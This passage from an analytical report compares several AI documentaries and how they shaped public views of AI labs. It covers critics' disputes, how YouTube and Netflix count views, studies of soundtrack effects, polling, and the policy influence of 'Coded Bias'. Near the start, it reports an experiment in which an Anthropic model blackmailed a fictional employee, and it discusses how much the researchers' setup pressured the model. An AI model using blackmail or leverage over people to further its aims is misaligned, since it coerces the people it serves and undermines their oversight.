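*AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* praised the film for starting a conversation instead of drawing conclusions, but the ending has a definite political aim. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused Roher of absorbing panic without investigating it. She also accused him of presenting Harris as a neutral figure between two camps, when Harris's organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the dinner in Paine's film.

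Her best example is an experiment in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee. Roher asks whether anyone had taught it to do that, and Ladish replies that it learned on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that the researchers had put strong pressure on the model and worked through hundreds of prompts first. They hadn't told it to blackmail anyone, so the result still matters, but viewers can't judge how much without knowing about the set-up. She is less convincing when she disputes the claim that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. She lists many laws that apply to AI, but most govern how people use it, and the speaker was talking about building it. She also calls the prominent pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky a fan-fiction author, which doesn't answer his argument.

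Thezvi answers the charge of false balance by saying that Roher openly lets himself be swayed by whoever is in front of him, and that people from opposing camps thought he had treated them fairly. The blogger also defends the polite interviews with executives, saying Roher lacked the technical knowledge to press them. These points support Roher's honesty, but they don't excuse leaving a factual claim such as Ladish's unchecked, because a fact-checker could have caught it after the interview.

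### "Ghost in the Machine"

Valerie Veatch also had some access to a laboratory, and it turned her against OpenAI. A friend signed her up for a group of artists testing Sora, the company's video generator. In *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, she told Documentary magazine's columnists anlen and Cizek that Sora produced racial stereotypes, and that a woman in a coffee shop wore less in each new version. She reported the problem and concluded that OpenAI did not care.

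Veatch paid for most of "Ghost in the Machine" (2026) herself, with a little grant money for archive footage. She recorded nearly forty interviews over Zoom, mostly with scholars and human rights activists. She said films hostile to technology struggle to find funding now that the distributors are technology companies. The Netflix release of "Coded Bias" is a counterexample, but a technology company can accept Kantayya's call for regulation much more easily than Veatch's conclusion that people should ask why they need AI at all.

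Veatch's main argument in *Ghost in the Machine* is historical. She opens with interviews that connect AI's roots with eugenics, the belief that some people are biologically superior and that societies should breed for traits such as intelligence (Gibson, 2026). She traces this connection through Nazi sterilisation and the physicist William Shockley to present-day Silicon Valley. She treats superintelligence as a fantasy that companies sell, and says the real dangers are the exploitation of data workers in Kenya, the environmental damage from data centres and the power of the data centres' owners.

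The history is worth knowing. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists. But medical researchers use Pearson's methods every day without sharing his politics, and the origins of an idea don't determine what a machine can do. Veatch's archive footage therefore can't establish her claim that it is "a lie" that a computer can think and will replace humanity. AI has also become much more capable since the premiere. Her case about the data workers is stronger, because their conditions would be just as bad whatever AI's origins were.

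Reviews ranged from TheWrap's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026), which called the film a "necessary Molotov cocktail", to InSession Film's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ is Already Behind the Times* (2026). In Review Online (2026) criticized the film's sloppy craft and found its plea to resist AI limp coming from a director who had used it. Before the premiere, Veatch had explained that the AI images, such as a dancing jug of Kool-Aid, are jokes at the technology's expense, and compared them to feminist video art that borrows the look of what it attacks. A label in the corner of the screen shows what is AI and what isn't.

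The labels address the worry about deception, but not really the reviewer's point about resistance. Veatch added them because her friends and family couldn't tell which images were AI-generated, which is awkward for a film that presents such images as obviously empty and wrong.

### The same speakers in different films

Paine's film has no central story, which makes it scattered but gives Russell time to make an argument, with an example and a reply to an objection. Russell also seems to appear in "The Thinking Game", since the film database Critic, Sir! lists him in the cast. Two of the remarks in that film, about keeping power forever and about an alien civilisation, are arguments he has made for years, so he is probably the speaker. If so, Kohs had footage of one of the best-known critics of the race to AGI and used it to set a mood.

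Hassabis doesn't appear in Paine's portrayal of DeepMind. Kohs's viewers get to know him at home and at work, and would find it hard to think of him as a threat. In "The AI Doc" he is one of several executives who answer Roher, a worried father. He says that coordination would have to be international and that a halt would need everyone's agreement, including China's. Kohs gets less from him about slowing down. Still, his answer to Roher is comfortable for the head of a laboratory because it always leaves the next step to someone else, and Roher doesn't ask what DeepMind would do alone.

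The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype, appears in both 2026 films. According to her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she agreed to "The AI Doc" because she thought Roher wanted to help viewers make sense of the debate. The newsletter dismisses the result as hype. She praised "Ghost in the Machine", which makes a case similar to her own. Still, the order of Roher's interviews supports part of her complaint. Bender and Gebru appear after speakers have predicted both extinction and paradise, which make almost any present injustice look minor. Engadget wanted to hear more from Gebru, who appears only briefly (*The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*). Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) reports that a panel at the college credited Roher with finding diverse voices but also thought the film amplified hype.

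### Nine warning signs

By the summer of 2026, AI documentaries were so common that their habits had become a joke. In Documentary magazine, anlen and Cizek (2026) listed nine signs that a film may reinforce the industry's myths, under the title *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026*. They admitted that they had only read about some of the films they had in mind, and they named none, so the comparisons below between specific films and their list are this report's own.

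| Warning sign | Closest match among Kohs's two films and these four |
|---|---|
| A former technology insider who regrets everything | "The AI Doc", loosely, through Harris, who once worked at Google |
| AI-generated images sold as a new experience | None; "Ghost in the Machine" uses such images as labelled jokes |
| A script written "entirely by AI" | None |
| Mostly white men who all know each other | "Do You Trust This Computer?" |
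| A first-time father musing about intelligence | "The AI Doc" |
| AI access to the wisdom of a beloved cultural figure | None |
| A game in which the subjects rehearse saving the world | None |
| Constant talk of a genie or Pandora's box | "Do You Trust This Computer?", though only once |
| An ending that asks what makes us human | "AlphaGo", loosely |

Paine's film fits the fourth sign closely. Only three of his 26 speakers are women, and he films several of the men having dinner together. Nolan makes the reference to Pandora's box. Nobody in "AlphaGo" asks the final question outright, but Lee Sedol comes close in his closing remark about why he plays Go.

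"Coded Bias" matches none of the signs on the list, and "The Thinking Game" matches almost none. One of Kohs's speakers compares progress in AI to a boulder gathering speed downhill, which is close to the genie on the list, but Kohs uses no AI script or anxious father. None of the signs covers a film whose subject paid for it and owns the copyright.

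## Have these films changed how the public sees AI laboratories and AGI?

"The Thinking Game" found an enormous audience for a film about proteins. It is much harder to tell whether it improved DeepMind's reputation or made AGI seem closer or safer, because its view count measures only how often the video was played. There is a stronger case that "Coded Bias" had political influence, though most of the credit belongs to research and campaigning that began before the film was finished.

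### Three hundred million views

By 29 December 2025, Hassabis had announced that the film had passed 200 million YouTube views in four weeks. The next day, Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO As 'The Thinking Game' Crosses 200* (2025) put the count at close to 217 million. Cohen's *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab* (2026) reported that it was nearing 300 million by 16 January. On 17 February, a blog post by the video-search company FindTube recorded 301,913,693 views. The film had gained almost five million views a day in early January, so growth seems to have slowed sharply after that.

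"AlphaGo" is the fairest comparison because, according to Engadget's *You can now watch a Google DeepMind doc for free*, it is also on YouTube, though it has been collecting views there for years. The other films reached most of their viewers in cinemas, on television or through streaming services, which measure audiences differently. Cinemas count tickets, while Netflix has since 2023 reported a title's views as total hours watched divided by running time. If 1,000 people watch the first ten minutes of an 84-minute film and leave, a cinema has sold 1,000 tickets and YouTube counts 1,000 views, but Netflix counts about 119.

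Promoters sometimes use an even looser figure, the number of people with access to a film. When "The AI Doc" reached Netflix in September 2026, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now conveniently see it. Most of them may never watch it. One of the first replies came from a reader in Australia who couldn't find the film on Amazon there or open the YouTube link.

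### What YouTube counts

The YouTube view count for "The Thinking Game" doesn't show how many people saw the film or how much of it they watched. Someone who watches it twice can add two views, while a teacher who shows it to thirty pupils adds one. A viewer who gives up early can count as much as one who stays to the end.

In August 2026 YouTube began counting a public view of a long video as soon as the first frame loads, according to Tubefilter, a newsletter about online video. Previously, someone had to watch for a certain time. Creators can still see the older measure, "engaged views", in private. The advertising company Agentio compared the two measures for over 75,000 videos and found that, on average, only six in ten public views were also engaged views. Tubefilter describes this as over-reporting by 40 per cent, but 100 public views for every 60 engaged views is an excess of 67 per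 cent. Home-page previews, autoplay and recommendations produced 38 per cent of public views, and only a fifth of those became engaged views.

The 200 million and 300 million figures for "The Thinking Game" predate this change, so reducing them by 40 per cent would be wrong. But a count taken now is not directly comparable with one from last winter.

The older counts also had problems. *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, by the video maker Geerling, described a sudden fall in view counts on many channels from August 2025, mostly among desktop viewers. Geerling's own views fell by 40 to 50 per cent in a month, but likes and comments held steady and revenue per thousand views almost doubled. That looks more like a change in how views were counted than a loss of viewers.

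Google owns both DeepMind and YouTube, so the company that paid for the film also runs the platform that recommends it and counts its views. Whether Google paid to promote the film there is an open question. YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* bans raising counts with automatic systems or by serving videos to unsuspecting viewers, but a distributor can still buy ordinary advertising. Holiday viewing, recommendations and advertising could each produce a steep rise followed by a plateau, so the pattern of growth doesn't show whether Google paid for promotion. The number of likes doesn't show this either. FindTube recorded 189,405, about one for every 1,600 views, but people who enjoy a film on a television may never press the button. Google could answer the question by publishing where the views came from and how long people watched.

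### What viewers said

Kohs told ProQuest (2025), which supplies research databases and films to libraries, that the film was meant to teach and not to scare, and was "ultimately positive and inspiring".

The site frontpage reproduces a discussion of the film on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One commenter called the film inspiring and praised DeepMind for having put science ahead of consumer products. Another called it propaganda before finishing it and thought it even worse by the end.

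In the most useful comment, a viewer reported that the film made them think seriously about what AI is for and conclude that AI-made cartoon cats are a waste, which they had not thought before. This is a small but real change in the viewer's opinion of which uses of AI are worthwhile, and Kohs's scenes of protein research could easily have caused it. It isn't evidence of whether the viewer trusts DeepMind to build AGI.

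Specialists in the same discussion were less impressed. A commenter with a doctorate in molecular biology objected to DeepMind's use of the word "solved". Another, who had competed in CASP, explained that predicting a protein's final shape is a different problem from explaining how the protein folds into it, and that researchers have made great progress only on the first. A viewer without that background is unlikely to notice the difference while watching the film.

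Knowing who paid for the film didn't necessarily put people off. Venkatarangan (2026), in *The thinking game and DeepMind story*, told readers that the company had co-produced it and recommended it anyway. FindTube's chief operating officer drew business lessons from it and came away strongly admiring Hassabis's courage. Chidambaram, in *The Thinking Game – Demis Hassabis*, thought it "doesn't look away from the risks", although the reviewers who disliked it had complained that it did. Ivanka Trump, a former presidential adviser, called it "amazing" and recommended it to her followers, according to Benzinga.

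These people chose to watch the film and write about it, so they are probably unlike most of the people behind the 300 million views. Their comments show that the same film can leave people with very different opinions, but not how common each opinion is.

### Music and the missing audience

In *Establishing counterpoints in the sonic framing of AI narratives*, Chubb and Beer (2023) looked at how sound in documentaries might affect people without their noticing. They took notes on the music and sound in ten films about AI and robots, including "AlphaGo" and "Coded Bias", interviewed five directors, composers and sound artists, and then sorted what they had heard by theme.

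They found that some soundtracks reinforce the usual stories about AI, which portray it as either a menace or a marvel. Their clearest example is from "Hyper Evolution", a BBC documentary about robots. Gentle strings accompany Erica, a very human-looking Japanese robot. When the film turns to Western attitudes, the music changes to an eerie, pounding synthesiser and the narration is full of words such as "terrifying". Other film-makers used sound to blur the distinction between people and machines. One sound designer, for example, put insect noises over pictures of neurons in the brain.

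The interviewees had no doubt that this works. One called film music "manipulative" and ranked it among a director's most powerful tools. But composers have a stake in believing that music matters, and Chubb and Beer, who describe their conclusions as preliminary, did not test any of the films on an audience. Their detailed examples also come from films other than "AlphaGo" and "Coded Bias", so the study provides little evidence about the effects of those two soundtracks.

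Chubb and Beer deliberately left film-makers' incentives out of their study, though they noticed that independent directors tended to use subtler sound than well-funded companies such as Netflix. A follow-up would need better information about who made each film, because Chubb and Beer list Netflix as the company behind "Coded Bias", which it only showed, and class "AlphaGo" as an independent or art-house film, although it started at Google.

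Nosal and colleagues tested how music in shark documentaries affects viewers. People watched the same minute of swimming sharks with ominous music, with uplifting music or in silence, and those who heard the ominous music rated sharks more negatively. Researchers could do the same with the footage of Lee Sedol's second game, showing it with and without the film's music and asking viewers how threatening AlphaGo seems. This would test the complaint in The Verge's review that the music signals when to be nervous.

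A minute of music is very different from a feature film, and an opinion that shifts straight after a clip may shift back by the following week. To measure the effect of "The Thinking Game", researchers would have to assign people at random to watch it or an unrelated film, and question both groups beforehand, afterwards and some months later. They would also need separate questions about trust in DeepMind, the likely arrival of AGI and the need for regulation, because a viewer might like Hassabis more after the film and also worry more that AGI is close.

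### Why polls can't settle it

Opinion polls track public attitudes over years, but they can't isolate the effect of one film. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. The sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 came in the months after ChatGPT appeared. None of the six films discussed here came out in either year, so public opinion about AI can evidently change a lot without them.

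Even a successful film's effect would be hard to detect in such figures. Suppose that a tenth of a country's adults watched "The Thinking Game", and that the share of those viewers who trust AI laboratories rose by ten percentage points. The national figure would rise by one point, which is less than the margin of error of about three points in a typical poll of 1,000 people.

A larger shift would be hard to attribute to the film, because so much else has happened since it reached YouTube. Alphabet's market value passed $4 trillion, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind, the laboratory's staff protested over a Pentagon contract, and "The AI Doc" opened in cinemas. People were also using AI products themselves. Comparing viewers with non-viewers wouldn't solve this, since people who choose to watch an 84-minute film about an AI company may well have liked the company already.

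### "Coded Bias" and Congress

The strongest case for political influence is "Coded Bias", because its main subject, Joy Buolamwini, reached lawmakers. But the film can't have caused her testimony to Congress in May 2019, because it was still being made. In TNW's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021), Kantayya said that she didn't know she had a film "until Joy testified before Congress", which gave her a character arc and an emotional journey.

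The same is true of other results that a viewer might credit to Kantayya. The companies in *Gender Shades* had improved their programs by 2019. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition business, while Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least temporarily. By then "Coded Bias" had played at the Sundance festival, but it didn't go on general release until November. The protests over the police killing of George Floyd are a far more obvious reason for the companies' timing, and critics already had evidence from the research.

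Kantayya added a story that people outside the field could follow. The film came to Netflix on 5 April 2021, so subscribers around the world could see police in London stop, search and fingerprint a schoolboy because of a false match. Few of them would have read a table of error rates. Kantayya told TNW that she couldn't have covered a similar police trial in the United States, because no law there would have given her access. She also said that viewers in democracies are shocked when a young woman in Hangzhou pays for groceries with her face and praises China's social credit system. That is the director's own impression, but it does concern how audiences reacted.

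Her policy proposals were not new either. She wanted a pause on face recognition and an American version of the European Union's data protection law, which had applied since 2018. She also backed a proposal by Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who appears in the film, for an agency to check algorithms before release, as the Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. The film may have won these ideas more supporters. Showing that it changed a law would require more direct evidence, such as a legislator who changed position after a screening.

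In the campaign around *The AI Doc*, the film came first and political pressure is meant to follow. The Center for Humane Technology offers viewers a discussion guide, a "roadmap" of seven principles with proposed laws, and a chance to join a group called the Human Movement. It asks supporters to share the film with five people and hold screenings, in the hope of creating "massive public pressure". The organisation could count how many people join the group after a screening, which would be better evidence of the film's influence than a view count. But its co-founder Tristan Harris helped prompt the film, and the organisation also does its own work on AI policy. If Congress adopted one of the seven principles, it would be hard to tell whether the film or the organisation's other work was responsible.
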